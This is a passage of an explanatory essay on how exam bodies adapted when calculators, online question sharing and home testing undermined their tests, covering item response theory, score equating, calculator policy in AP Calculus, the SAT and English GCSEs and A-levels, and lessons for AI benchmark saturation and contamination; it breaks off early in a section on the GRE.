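# How exam and admissions bodies adapted when technology broke their tests, and what this suggests for AI evaluation

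## How a test measures ability, and how new technology can break it

An examination is a set of tasks that an institution gives people to judge what they know or can do. Schools, universities and professional bodies use the results to award qualifications and choose among applicants, and many run the same examination for decades, in new versions. Over the past half century, new technology has several times undermined a test that had worked well enough. Pocket calculators did part of the work that mathematics papers asked of candidates. The internet let test takers share live questions and made it easy to get ready-made essays for coursework. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed supervised exam rooms in 2020, some testing bodies moved their tests to candidates' own computers at home.

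People who evaluate artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. They compare AI models by giving them fixed sets of questions, but the models either reach the top of the scale or turn out to have been trained on the questions. Exam bodies have dealt with such failures for much longer. How much of their experience applies to AI depends on how a test works.

### What a score stands for

A school mathematics paper might ask what an £84 coat costs after a 15% price cut. The answer is £71.40. The examiner wants to know whether the candidate can work with percentages. That ability is the construct, the ability or knowledge that the examiner intends to measure. The coat question is an item, a single question or task in a test.

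An examiner can see a candidate's answers but can't directly observe the construct, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, gives an example from university mathematics. Anyone can count how many textbook linear algebra questions a system answers correctly, but "mathematical reasoning" is an abstract idea that needs a definition and indirect evidence.

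A paper also has room for perhaps forty items out of the thousands that would fit the construct, so the score is an estimate from a sample. Suppose a candidate could answer 70% of all the questions on percentages that an examiner might write. On a paper of forty such questions, drawn at random, the candidate would get 28 right on average, but the score would typically vary by about three either way depending on which questions were drawn. Two candidates who score 27 and 30 may well be equally good. A longer paper reduces this error, but not the risk that the items measure something other than the construct.

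Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The American professional standards for testing, whose definition Shepard (2016) treats as the consensus of the field, tie validity to a particular interpretation and use of the scores. A good mark on percentages might be decent evidence that a sixteen-year-old can cope with shop prices but weak evidence that they are ready for an engineering degree. Even within a single use, an item can measure something other than what the examiner intended. A candidate who is still learning English may stumble over the wording, so the item partly measures reading. A candidate with a calculator may get £71.40 without being able to multiply on paper. Whether that matters depends on whether the examiner meant the construct to include written arithmetic, or only the knowledge that a 15% cut means multiplying by 0.85.

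In testing, discrimination is how well an item or a whole test separates stronger from weaker test takers. The simplest index, given in Newsom's (2025) lecture slides on psychological measurement, is the share of high scorers who get the item right minus the share of low scorers who do. If 85% of the strongest candidates and 35% of the weakest price the coat correctly, the index is 0.50. If the shares are 98% and 95%, it is 0.03, and the item barely separates the two groups. A negative index, where low scorers do better than high scorers, usually means that something is wrong with the item. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an essay urging AI evaluators to learn from human testing, describes such a case from a reading-comprehension test for AI. The item was about why demand for rentals had fallen, and weaker systems were more likely to be marked correct because the people who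 labelled the answers had made an error.

### Ability, difficulty and information

Item response theory, which psychologists have developed since the 1950s, puts difficulty and discrimination into one formula. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI systems, applies it to AI models as well as to people. In the two-parameter version,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

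Here P is the probability that a test taker answers the item correctly, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, on a scale whose zero point is set by convention. The item's difficulty, b, lies on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination. When θ equals b, the formula gives P = 0.5, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a test taker one unit above b succeeds 73% of the time, and one two units above succeeds 88% of the time. A larger a makes the curve steeper around b, so with a = 2, a test taker only one unit above b succeeds 88% of the time.

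For a person, P remains a modelling assumption, because nobody can answer the coat question fifty times as if for the first time. But an evaluator can ask an AI model the same question fifty times and count the correct answers, provided the model keeps no memory between attempts and its output is somewhat random.

The formula also shows how much a tester learns from each answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, another chapter of the textbook, measures this by the item's information, a²P(1 − P), which reduces to P(1 − P) when a = 1. It then peaks at 0.25, when the test taker has an even chance of answering correctly. At a 95% success rate it is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The tester could have predicted that answer, so seeing it adds little. If answers are independent once ability is fixed, the information from separate items adds up, so a tester can calculate how many easy items give as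 much information as a hundred well-chosen ones.

| Success rate | Ability minus difficulty (θ − b, with a = 1) | Information per item | Items needed to match 100 at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.16 | about 156 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.0475 | about 526 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | about 2,525 |

The loss also shows in the scores. If two test takers are half a unit of ability apart, the stronger one scores 62% on items where the weaker one scores 50%, but only 97% on items where the weaker one scores 95%. The gap in ability is the same, but the two-point difference is much harder to distinguish from noise. Adaptive tests therefore choose later items based on earlier answers, so that the test taker has about an even chance of answering most of them correctly.

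### Keeping scores comparable

An exam that runs more than once needs new questions. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988), a teaching module for test developers, begins with a student who takes a college admissions test twice and does better the second time. If the questions were the same, the student might have improved only because they had seen them before. If the questions are new, the two scores can't be compared directly, because no two versions of a test are exactly equally hard. Test developers therefore adjust scores from different versions so that they mean the same thing, which is called equating. A common method uses anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions.

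In Kolen's worked example, a 100-question test has two versions. Group A averages 72 on the first, and group B, tested on another date, averages 77 on the second. Group B may be more able, or the second version may be easier, and the averages alone don't show which. Twenty questions appear in both versions, and A gets 65% of them right against 75% for B. B is ten percentage points ahead on these shared questions but only five ahead on the full test, so the second version looks about five points harder. A crude equating would therefore count a 77 on the second version as an 82 on the first. Kolen warns that this greatly oversimplifies the real procedure, which might even lead to the opposite conclusion about which version was harder.

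The method depends heavily on the anchors. In the handbook chapter *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) repeats the long-standing advice to use at least 20 anchor items, or 20% of the test, and to make them representative of the whole test. Keeping them secret matters as much. Suppose that Kolen's twenty shared questions had formed a separate section that did not count towards the score, that they had leaked to much of group B, and that B was really no abler than A. Then the second version would have been five points easier than the first, and its scores should come down by five. The examiner, going by the anchors, would add five instead. Everyone who took the second version would end up with a score ten points too high, including candidates who had never seen a leaked question.

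Whatever anchors are used, equating can adjust for differences in difficulty but not in content, as Kolen stresses. According to Moses, equating requires that the versions measure the same construct and that candidates take them with the same instructions, timing and aids, and in the same mode, on paper or on a computer. Real tests meet these conditions imperfectly, so a small change need not make scores incomparable. But allowing calculators may change the construct, and moving a test from a hall to candidates' homes changes its conditions. An institution that makes such a change cannot assume that the old scale still applies.

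### Three ways a measure breaks

New technology can damage a test by doing the task, by making the items known, or by removing supervision.

A calculator does the arithmetic in the coat question. The candidate keys in 84 × 0.85 and copies down the result. The item becomes easier for everyone, and if written arithmetic had separated strong candidates from weak ones, the item also loses most of its discrimination. Writing new questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the calculator does the arithmetic in those too. The examiner has to either ban calculators and enforce the ban, or decide that the construct was an ability that calculators don't affect.

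Items become known when, for example, a morning candidate posts the coat question and its answer online and an afternoon candidate memorises "£71.40". The construct is still sound, and fresh questions help, though they have to be written and tried out. Testers track item exposure, which is how often an item has already appeared, to judge how likely later test takers are to know it. Moses recounts that, long before the internet, the designers of the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War, shuffled items at random across several forms to prevent cheating. Online sharing made remembered questions from tests such as the GRE, used for graduate admissions, available to strangers within hours.

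A test can also break when it loses proctoring, the supervision of test takers in a room or over a camera. Suppose a candidate answers the coat question at home with an older sister at the table. Even if the question is secret and well designed and no machine is involved, the examiner cannot tell whether θ in the formula is the candidate's ability or the sister's.

These failures often occur together. In an unsupervised room, a candidate can use a phone both to do the arithmetic and to find a leaked answer. Essays written at home were already open to outside help before chatbots could write them. It is still useful to identify which failure did the damage, because the remedy for one may not fix another. Candidates can still get help with new questions if nobody is supervising them, and supervision does not stop them from remembering answers they read online.

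### When the test taker is an AI model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI models. It is one kind of capability evaluation, a term that covers any test of what a model can do, including simulated environments and grading by experts. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks and school exams share a basic structure, since both use a table of who answered which item correctly to infer an ability that nobody can observe directly. It also cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, in which about 22% came without any definition of what they measured. Evaluators cannot judge whether a benchmark is valid if it does not define the construct it is meant to measure.

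Saturation is the point at which a test no longer reliably separates the best models. Most of this follows from the table of information values, since a benchmark on which every leading model scores 95% or more provides little information about their order. Saturation can happen without cheating, because the models may really have learned to do the tasks. Exam bodies seldom face this situation, because one year's sixteen-year-olds are about as able as the last year's.

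Faulty items add to the problem near the top of a ranking, where small differences in score decide the order. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, contain errors. The scoring for one item accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When researchers removed the faulty items, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models. A ranking that changes this much when faulty items are removed is not strong evidence of which model is best at mathematics.

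Contamination is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. Zhuang and colleagues compare it to an exam candidate seeing questions beforehand, which describes the effect on the score well but the cause less well. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, so they can include a published benchmark unintentionally. They also have little incentive to take great care. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* describes contamination as rational behaviour for a developer whose market value depends on its ranking.

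Suppose a model can solve half the items in a benchmark and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of all the items. It gets that 30% right, and it solves half of the remaining 70%, which adds another 35%. It therefore scores 65%, although its true ability is 50%. The score would stay at 50% if the model had memorised only items it could already solve, and would rise to 80% if it had memorised only items it could not solve.

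A model with true success rate p and memorised share m scores m + (1 − m)p. A common extension of item response theory has the same form, with a third parameter that allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Zhuang and colleagues use this similarity to propose that an unusually high guessing parameter can be a sign of contamination, and they confirmed this in controlled trials on three benchmarks.

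The formula also implies that memorisation raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. With 30% of the items memorised, a model that could solve 20% scores 44%, while one that could solve 90% scores 93%. If every model has memorised the same share, they keep the same order, but the gaps between them shrink by 30%. If the shares differ, the order can change. For example, the model with a true rate of 50% and a score of 65% will rank above an uncontaminated model that scores 60%.

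Average scores alone rarely reveal this. In an example from Kolen's module, the average on a 40-item test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The test has a different version each year, so the rise could come from abler candidates or easier questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in AI results. MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, was designed to be harder than its predecessor, MMLU, but newer models scored markedly higher on it than older models had on MMLU. Without the models' answers to individual items, nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from capability and how much from contamination.

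### Why a damaged measure stays in use

Institutions usually keep a test for a while after it fails, partly because scores must stay comparable across years. A university may have to choose between applicants who sat the test on different dates, and it needs a given score to mean the same for each of them. A test with a new construct or new conditions may need a new scale, and then the old and new scores can't be compared directly. Kolen considers one obvious shortcut, which is to set the average of every sitting to the same number. This would reward candidates for sitting the test alongside a weaker group and hide any real change in standards over time.

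Universities also write test scores into their entry requirements, and scholarship committees write them into their rules, so a testing body that changes its scale makes work for institutions it does not control. Developers, customers and policymakers similarly rely on benchmark results to judge models. The need for a common measure conflicts with the need for a secure one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* notes that a benchmark must be public enough for wide adoption and private enough that developers cannot game it.

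A damaged test may still provide some information. Evenly spread contamination, as in the arithmetic above, doesn't change the ranking, and a saturated benchmark can still show that a new model is much worse than the leaders. Keeping such a test for a year or two while building a replacement can be sensible. Keeping it is harder to defend once it no longer serves the purpose people use it for. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for offensive output from language models, could no longer distinguish between several versions of OpenAI's GPT, but researchers were still using it widely after 2024.

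## Calculators in mathematics exams in the United States and England

In a national assessment of 1977–78, more than 85% of American 17-year-olds had access to at least one calculator, according to *Calculators in Testing Situations*. This did not immediately break mathematics exams, because calculators are visible and an exam body that supervises its candidates can make them leave their calculators outside. The harder question was whether an exam without calculators would still measure something that schools taught and universities wanted.

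Authorities in the United States and England changed their calculator rules in opposite directions. The College Board, the American non-profit association that runs the SAT admissions test and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, started with calculator-free papers and later allowed calculators. School exams in England had come to be designed for students with calculators, and the authorities then banned them from part of the exam. AP Calculus and the English exam for sixteen-year-olds now both have some parts with a calculator and some without, while the SAT allows one throughout.

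### One question, three kinds of calculator

An exam question in either country could ask for the width of a rectangular garden that is 7 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 120 square metres.

Without a calculator, the candidate calls the garden's width w, writes w(w + 7) = 120 and rearranges this to w² + 7w − 120 = 0. Since 15 and −8 multiply to −120 and add to 7, the equation becomes (w + 15)(w − 8) = 0. This gives w = 8 or w = −15, and a width can't be negative, so the garden is 8 metres wide. A correct answer is decent evidence that the candidate can turn words into an equation, factorise a quadratic and reject an impossible solution, though someone who knows their times tables might just spot that 8 × 15 is 120.

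A basic four-function calculator makes that kind of spotting routine. The candidate tries 7 × 14 and gets 98, tries 9 × 16 and gets 144, and then finds 8 × 15. The item now measures whether the candidate understands area and can search in an orderly way. The examiner might change the area to 100 so that the width is no longer a whole number, but a few more trials give 7.09. Trial and error doesn't work if the question asks for the exact width, (√449 − 7)/2.

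It does not work against a computer algebra system (CAS), which manipulates symbols as well as numbers and has been available on some handheld calculators since the 1990s. The candidate can type in w(w + 7) = 100 and read off both exact solutions. They still have to write the equation and discard the negative root, so the garden question keeps part of its value. If the question had been "solve w² + 7w − 100 = 0", a correct answer would show little more than that the candidate could enter an equation into a calculator.

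As with the price of the coat, the damage depends on what the question is meant to test. An examiner who wants to know whether candidates can model a situation may be happy to let the calculator solve the equation, since factorising mistakes would only obscure that skill, but one who wants to know whether they can solve quadratics can no longer use the question. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the American teachers' association, similarly held that these machines raise the same question about paper-and-pencil algebra and calculus that simpler calculators had raised about arithmetic.

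### AP Calculus, 1983 to 1995

AP Calculus is a college-level course taught in high school, and a good exam grade can earn students university credit. According to Ransom's *Some History of the AP Calculus Curriculum and Exam 1969-2022*, candidates could use a scientific calculator in 1983 and 1984, when the exam had five long written questions instead of the earlier seven. From 1985 the exam had six written questions and did not allow calculators. Scientific calculators were allowed again in 1993 and 1994, and in 1995 graphing calculators, which can plot functions, replaced them for some of the questions.

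Ransom, who has helped score the exams since 1991, does not explain why the first attempt ended after two years. Fairness to students without a calculator is a likely reason, but this is inferred from the College Board's later policies, where it is a recurring concern.

The return of calculators was much better prepared. Kupin and Whittington (1988), in *A Survey of the Use of Hand Calculators and Microcomputers*, polled teachers of college mathematics on what they used in first-year classes, to help the College Board decide whether to allow calculators on standardised tests. From 1990 the committee of school and university teachers in charge of AP Calculus urged schools to use graphing calculators in lessons, five years before the exam required them. A survey of high schools and colleges also confirmed that the machines would be easy to obtain and widely accepted, according to the programme's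 announcement of the new exam, reposted to a mailing list in Nava (1995), *Calculadoras gráficas nas provas especificas americanas (AP test)*.

The 1995 exam began with 25 multiple-choice questions that candidates answered without any calculator, so that the examiners could still test basic skills. Candidates could use graphing calculators on the other 15 multiple-choice questions and all six written ones, though most of these questions did not require one.

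Changes in content took longer. David Bressoud, who chaired the committee from 1999 to 2005, describes them in an overview for Howell's *AP Calculus Teacher's Guide* (2007). The committee rewrote the topic outlines at about the time it introduced the graphing calculator, giving more weight to graphs, tables and justifying answers, but candidates first faced the new expectations in 1998. In 2000 the committee split the written section into three questions with a calculator and three without.

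### The exam today

Candidates now spend much more of the exam without a calculator than they did in 1995. College Board's *Clarifications and Exam Updates for 2026-27* gives the May 2026 format, and its student page gives the slightly shorter 2027 format.

| AP Calculus AB exam | Multiple choice, no calculator | Multiple choice, graphing calculator | Written, no calculator | Written, graphing calculator |
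|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| May 2026 | 30 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| May 2027 | 29 | 13 | 4 | 2 |

AP Calculus embraced the graphing calculator in 1995 and is still known for it, but the College Board has since kept the calculator while steadily reducing its role. The calculator-free part took 45 of 180 minutes in 1995, a quarter of the exam, and 120 of 195 minutes in May 2026, about three-fifths. In 2027 the calculator-free questions will carry 68% of the score. Howell's guide justifies the calculator-free parts on the grounds that students should be able to differentiate and integrate by hand.

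For the remaining parts, the examiners assume that every candidate's calculator can do the four things listed on College Board's *AP Calculus* page: plot the graph of a function in any chosen window, solve equations numerically, and calculate derivatives and definite integrals numerically. Candidates may use these features without showing their working, but must write down the equation, derivative or integral that the calculator evaluated.

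Suppose a question asks for the area under the curve y = e^(−x²) between x = 0 and x = 1. The usual method of finding an antiderivative fails, because no combination of standard functions has e^(−x²) as its derivative. The candidate instead writes ∫₀¹ e^(−x²) dx = 0.747, using a calculator to evaluate the integral to the three decimal places that the examiners expect. The written integral shows that the candidate knew what to calculate.

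A candidate who uses any other feature must also show the mathematics. Many graphing calculators can find the lowest point of a curve automatically, for example, but the candidate must still find it by calculus and write out the steps. This rule keeps the exam testing the intended skills without anyone having to police the calculators. It cannot work for multiple-choice questions, because nobody reads the working, so the College Board relies on choosing questions that do not favour more powerful calculators.

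*Advanced Placement Calculus is not College Calculus*, published in the Nonpartisan Education Review, argues that the calculator questions are contrived and test whether teachers have taught the calculator. The criticism has some merit, because an exam that requires a calculator must include questions that need one. But integrals that nobody can do by hand are common in science and engineering, and an exam without calculators has to avoid them or supply their values.

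College Board's *AP Exams Calculator Policy* for 2026–27 approves several calculators with computer algebra systems, including the TI-89, but bars any calculator with a typewriter-style keyboard, such as the TI-92 Plus. The TI-89 performs the same kind of symbolic algebra and calculus as the TI-92, according to Andrews University's *Calculator Policy for the 2005–06 School Year*. The rule treats the keyboard as the boundary between a calculator and a computer, though the keyboard has little effect on how either machine handles a calculus question.

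### What the trials found

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which helps write the College Board's exams, tested calculator use on a large scale before the 1993 exam. In Morgan and Stevens's *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use* (1991), nearly 7,000 students from more than 400 high schools took experimental versions of the AP Calculus exams. Section I had 40 items written to be solvable without a calculator, and about half the students could use one. Section II had items that required a calculator, and all the students could use one.

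Calculators substantially improved scores on 3 of the 40 items in Section I. On the other 37, they helped little or not at all, although students with calculators scored higher overall. Careful question writing could therefore make most of a calculus exam resistant to the calculators of 1991. This result provides little evidence about exams written without calculators in mind, or about machines with a computer algebra system.

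The Section I items also had higher internal consistency among students without calculators, meaning that the items tended to rank those students more similarly. Calculators may have lowered consistency by adding differences between machines, or in how students used them, that had nothing to do with calculus.

Students who owned graphing calculators, or calculators that could take derivatives, did better than students with scientific ones. At least part of the gap probably came from the students and their schools, because the higher-scoring group was ahead on both sections, including the one where no item needed a calculator. Morgan and Stevens also compared men and women, using a method that looks for items on which one group does worse than its overall performance would predict. By that measure, the items that needed a calculator were relatively harder for women than the items that did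 not.

In *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995) used a cleaner design, giving 70 SAT mathematics questions to college-bound students from 275 high schools and letting a random half use calculators. Because the halves were chosen at random, differences between them are good evidence of the calculators' effect. Men and women gained about equally, as did White, African American and Asian American students, while Latino students gained slightly more. Students who routinely used calculators in classroom tests had a relative advantage. Calculators made no real difference to the time pressure on students.

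Bridgeman and colleagues' most useful findings for an examiner are those on single items. A calculator made some items easier and some harder, and had no effect on the difficulty of others. It could also raise or lower an item's validity as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Because they saw effects on both easy and difficult items, an examiner can't tell from an item's difficulty whether a calculator will make it a worse test, and has to try it out with and without one.

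Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, examined SAT items that become unsuitable when candidates have a calculator, because they then measure quite different skills. Such an item may still produce a plausible spread of scores, so the problem may not show up in average scores.

Their second study concerned anchor items. If a new group answers the anchors with calculators and an equally able earlier group answered them without, the new group can appear more able than it is, much as it would if the anchors had leaked. Dorans and Lawrence found that both groups must take the anchors under the same calculator condition, and they describe a special equating study to adjust for a change in a test's calculator policy.

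After calculators had become established, *Calculator Access, Use, and Type in Relation to Performance on the SAT* (Scheuneman, Camara and colleagues, 2002) examined how candidates' scores related to whether they had a calculator, how they used it and what type it was. This is a useful check on what happens outside a trial, but it can't replace the random assignment of the 1995 study, because candidates who own a good calculator may differ from the others in many ways.

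### The SAT from optional handheld to built-in calculator

In the autumn of 1990, the College Board's trustees approved calculators for the SAT as part of a wider set of changes. *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring '94 Test* (Pitsch, 1990) described them as the test's most substantive in decades. Candidates would also have to produce their own answers to a fifth of the mathematics questions instead of choosing from options. The trustees had put off the decision in September, partly because of questions about calculators. More than 1.7 million students took the SAT each year, and the changes would cost $20 million. The new test did not start until March 1994.

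The new SAT let candidates bring any four-function, scientific or graphing calculator, but no question required one. Horn (1993), in *New SAT allows HP48!*, reposted the policy for owners of the HP48, one of the most powerful calculators of the day. The College Board reported that the type of calculator had no significant effect on performance in its field trials. This is compatible with the AP results, because the SAT tested much less advanced mathematics and the AP study did not assign calculators at random.

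Computer algebra systems (CAS) eventually became a problem for this open policy. A later paper version of the SAT had a portion without calculators, but the digital test, launched in 2023, allows them for every mathematics question, according to the *SAT Calculator Guide* from the test-preparation company EPIC Prep. The testing software includes a Desmos graphing calculator, which candidates can use instead of bringing their own, according to College Board's *SAT Testing Rules*.

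Such a test has no calculator-free section to which algebra items could be moved. In 2025 the College Board barred CAS calculators from the SAT, starting with the August test. Its statement, reposted by critor (2025) in *Nouvelles règles SAT 2025 interdisant calculatrices CAS*, gave fairness to all students as the reason. The College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* describes the new guidelines as a clarification of existing policy, made necessary by the spread of CAS technology, but they banned some calculators that had been acceptable the year before.

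The same organisation therefore approves a TI-89 for AP Calculus and excludes it from the SAT. The format of the two exams helps explain the difference. AP Calculus candidates do most of their exam without a calculator and must show their steps in the written part, while SAT candidates can use a calculator throughout and nobody marks their working.

### Candidates who cannot afford a good calculator

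The oldest objection to calculators in exams is that richer candidates will have better ones. Nava raised a version of it against the 1995 announcement. He had not been able to afford a graphing calculator, which cost about $100, but had still received a 5, the top grade, on the harder of the two AP Calculus exams. He didn't see why later students should have to spend the money.

The College Board rejected suggestions that it hand every SAT candidate the same calculator on the day of the exam. Mathematics educators had advised against it because candidates make mistakes on an unfamiliar machine. *Living in a Mathematical World* (Countryman and Wilson, 1991), an article by two teachers in the College Board's own magazine, argued that exams should require calculators. It reasoned that optional calculators would give an advantage to students who could afford them, while a requirement would oblige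 school districts to provide them, as they already provided safe sports equipment.

The SAT trial partly supports the College Board. The main ethnic groups and both sexes gained about equally from calculators, but students who used them routinely did relatively better, so classroom access mattered even when everyone was allowed a calculator in the test. Countryman and Wilson's argument also depends on whether poor districts do pay for calculators. In AP Calculus, the College Board tried to limit the problem by designing questions around the four basic capabilities. Its committee admits that it could not write an exam fair to all students if their calculators differed too widely.

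The built-in Desmos calculator is a better solution than any of these. Every candidate has the same one at no extra cost, and students can use Desmos in class all year, which addresses the old concern about unfamiliar machines. According to the College Board's 2025 policy, it was built into most of the AP exams that allowed calculators that year. Access is still not completely equal, because candidates may bring their own calculators, including CAS models for AP Calculus.

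### England takes the calculator away again

English pupils take the GCSE at about sixteen, and those who want to go to university usually take A-levels two years later. By the mid-1990s both exams were designed for pupils with calculators. Wilson wrote in *Answers at the touch of a button* that some GCSE questions could be realistic only because pupils had calculators, which also allowed A-level statistics questions to use real data. Scientific calculators started at about £5, a good graphing calculator cost £55, and the new TI-92, which had a computer algebra system (CAS), cost £200. The exam authorities had already banned CAS machines from A-level exams.

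Concern then spread to basic calculators. British pupils were up to two years behind many of their European counterparts in some areas of mathematics, and the head of the School Curriculum and Assessment Authority, the government's curriculum agency, said that primary schools overused calculators. The school inspectorate disputed that open access to calculators made children dependent on them. The government sided with the agency, and national tests for younger pupils came to include a calculator-free paper.

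The agency next proposed that candidates should earn 25% of A-level mathematics marks without a calculator. It wanted to make the exam more rigorous because university departments had complained that new students lacked basic skills. Tes' *Anger greets calculator ban* reported critics' allegation that the agency had in effect rewritten the A-level in three days. The agency had also overruled its own drafting committee, which wanted no changes for the time being. Margaret Brown, a professor of mathematics education at King's College London, could understand a ban on machines that do algebra but called a ban on scientific calculators farcical. She doubted that A-level candidates should write out long divisions.

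Gillian Shephard, the education secretary, approved the rule early in 1997. Tes' *Calculator ban causes further dismay* (1997) reported that it would be hard to apply to the A-level, which from 2000 would consist of six modules, each with a short exam. To make 25% of the A-level calculator-free, the boards would have to split these exams into even shorter papers or, more probably, ban calculators in two whole modules, a third of the total. A chief examiner warned that examiners would distort some topics to suit papers with or without a calculator. The rule also covered further maths, the extra A-level for the strongest candidates, although an exam board spokesman saw no need for them to show that they could work without a calculator.

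The rules that candidates eventually faced were milder. By 2000, part of the A-level limited them to scientific calculators. In the A-level that schools were still teaching in 2015, one unit banned calculators and the others allowed graphing calculators.

GCSE candidates first sat part of the exam without a calculator in 2000. Roger Porkess, who led a project that develops mathematics syllabuses, complained in Tes' *Myth of a golden age* that these papers were still designed for calculator use. The official document that governed them had not changed, so the questions were much the same as the year before. He thought a calculator-free paper should contain calculations that people do better in their heads. For example, a pupil who sees that three CDs at £14.99 each cost 3 × £15 less 3p doesn't need a calculator. A paper full of awkward multiplications mostly makes candidates work longer for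 the same marks.

GCSE mathematics then had three tiers of difficulty, and Porkess reports that the effects differed between them. In the highest tier the change made little difference, because the candidates could do the sums and only 17% of the syllabus was number work. The weaker candidates in the middle tier did worse on the non-calculator paper than on the calculator paper. They knew what to do, and often wrote the right numbers at the top and bottom of a percentage calculation, but then got the sum wrong. In the lowest tier the effect was smaller, because many candidates got stuck earlier, on whether to add or multiply.

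This evidence comes from examiners' impressions and a reading of scripts, without the controls of the American trials. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the garden question. Taking away the calculator adds written arithmetic to what a question requires, and candidates who would otherwise have succeeded lose the most marks as a result. If the paper is otherwise unchanged, the exam then measures more written arithmetic, whether or not anybody has decided that it should.

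### Why Ofqual stopped listing functions

When England reformed its GCSEs and A-levels in the 2010s, the exams regulator, Ofqual, at first tightened the rules on calculators. In the old GCSE, calculator-free questions carried between 25% and 50% of the mathematics marks. Ofqual raised the minimum to 33%. It also wrote restrictions on calculator types and functions into its own regulations for the first time, copying them from a joint policy of the exam boards, the organisations that write and mark the papers. *Regulating Use of Calculators in New GCSEs, AS and A Levels* (2015) explains that Ofqual feared a powerful enough calculator would make an exam test skill with the machine instead of mathematical skill.

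Ofqual had planned the same restrictions for A-level mathematics, but comments on the plan made it reconsider. The rules would restrict calculators in mathematics but not in subjects such as physics, where the same concerns applied. They might also fall behind technology and need constant revision. Teachers would ask Ofqual to rule on individual models, which it was badly placed to do, because whether a function undermines an exam depends on what the board is trying to assess. These difficulties applied equally to the GCSE rules Ofqual had already made.

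In December 2015 Ofqual proposed to drop the limits on calculator functions and to require exam boards to ensure that any exam allowing calculators remained fit for purpose. Most of the 43 responses supported this. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA) strongly disagreed, and wanted Ofqual to recognise explicitly that mathematics may need different rules from subjects that use it as a tool. Other respondents wanted particular functions banned or feared that differing rules would confuse schools.

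Ofqual went ahead in April 2016. In *Decisions on regulating use of calculators in new GCSEs* (2016), it agreed that some functions pose particular risks in mathematics, but replied that the boards could restrict them subject by subject and could also design exams that made good use of technology. It made a concession on transparency by requiring each board to publish its approach. The requirement that 33% to 50% of GCSE mathematics marks be calculator-free remained.

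Little changed in the exam hall, because the boards could keep their joint policy. Ofqual had previously been unable to act against a board merely for ignoring that policy, but it could now act if a board let any type of calculator undermine an exam.

The College Board's experience suggests that Ofqual was right about lists. The keyboard rule allowed one calculator and banned another that did the same algebra, and by 2025 the SAT's description of forbidden features no longer covered the machines on sale. But a rule about outcomes depends on how well people check those outcomes. Schools want to know in September whether they can buy a particular model, and they can't tell from the phrase "fit for purpose", so the exam boards in England still have to write a list.

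### Did calculators force the change?

The dates do not fit well with the common account of this history as a simple case of technology overrunning an exam. Most American teenagers had access to a calculator fifteen years before the SAT allowed one, and in between, AP Calculus went back to a calculator-free exam for eight years. Supervisors could keep calculators out, and the 1991 trial showed that examiners could write calculus questions on which a calculator made little difference.

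Teaching had changed by 1990. A reformer named Ralston, presenting a panel's report on school mathematics, argued that the curriculum should change first, because a new curriculum would force changes in textbooks, teacher training and tests (Education Week, 1988). Soon afterwards the national teachers' association called for schools to make calculators available to all pupils at all times. In 1992 the College Board wrote that its new SAT policy would make the test consistent with the direction of mathematics education, and cited the support of five professional bodies.

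Calculators nevertheless prompted the curriculum reform. Ralston argued for the reform because technology was spreading, and he predicted that every student would have a calculator by 2000. Most plausibly, calculators changed what teachers thought was worth teaching, and the exams then changed to match.

Exam bodies encouraged changes in teaching as well as responding to them. The AP Calculus exam began to require graphing calculators in 1995, when only 37% of first-semester calculus students at four-year colleges used them, according to Bressoud's figures. By 2000 the share was 52%. The AP Calculus committee had spent five years urging schools to adopt the calculators, although Bressoud wrote that it could never be ahead of most colleges because its job was to match what they taught.

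England had the same calculators as the United States but moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that the technology didn't decide the outcome. Complaints from universities, worries about mental arithmetic, and ministers mattered more there. The exam board OCR's *A box of Christmas consultation crackers* said calculators in exams had been "a fetish of politicians" over the years.

The computer algebra system (CAS) comes closest to being a technology that forced exam bodies to act. It does the algebra that many school questions are meant to test, and it has spread to handhelds that a supervisor cannot easily distinguish from ordinary calculators. English authorities banned it from A-level within a few years of its arrival. The College Board does not ban it from AP Calculus, where most of the marks now come from parts of the exam that do not allow calculators. It needed a ban for the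 SAT only after it dropped that test's calculator-free portion.

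## The GRE and exam questions shared online, 1994–2011

Exam supervisors can't stop candidates from remembering the questions. This did little harm to the paper version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which applicants to many American graduate schools take, because in 1994 it ran four times a year with a different set of questions each time. But ETS, which runs the GRE, also offered a computer version almost every day and reused the same questions.

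### Why the computer test reused questions

ETS launched the computer version of the GRE in 1992 and made it adaptive in 1993, according to Wendler and Bridgeman's *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (2014), ETS's own history of the exam. The adaptive test chose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, which made it about half as long as the paper test. Candidates could also pick their own test date. About 100,000 of the 420,000 people who took the GRE in 1994 took it on computer, according to Deseret News.

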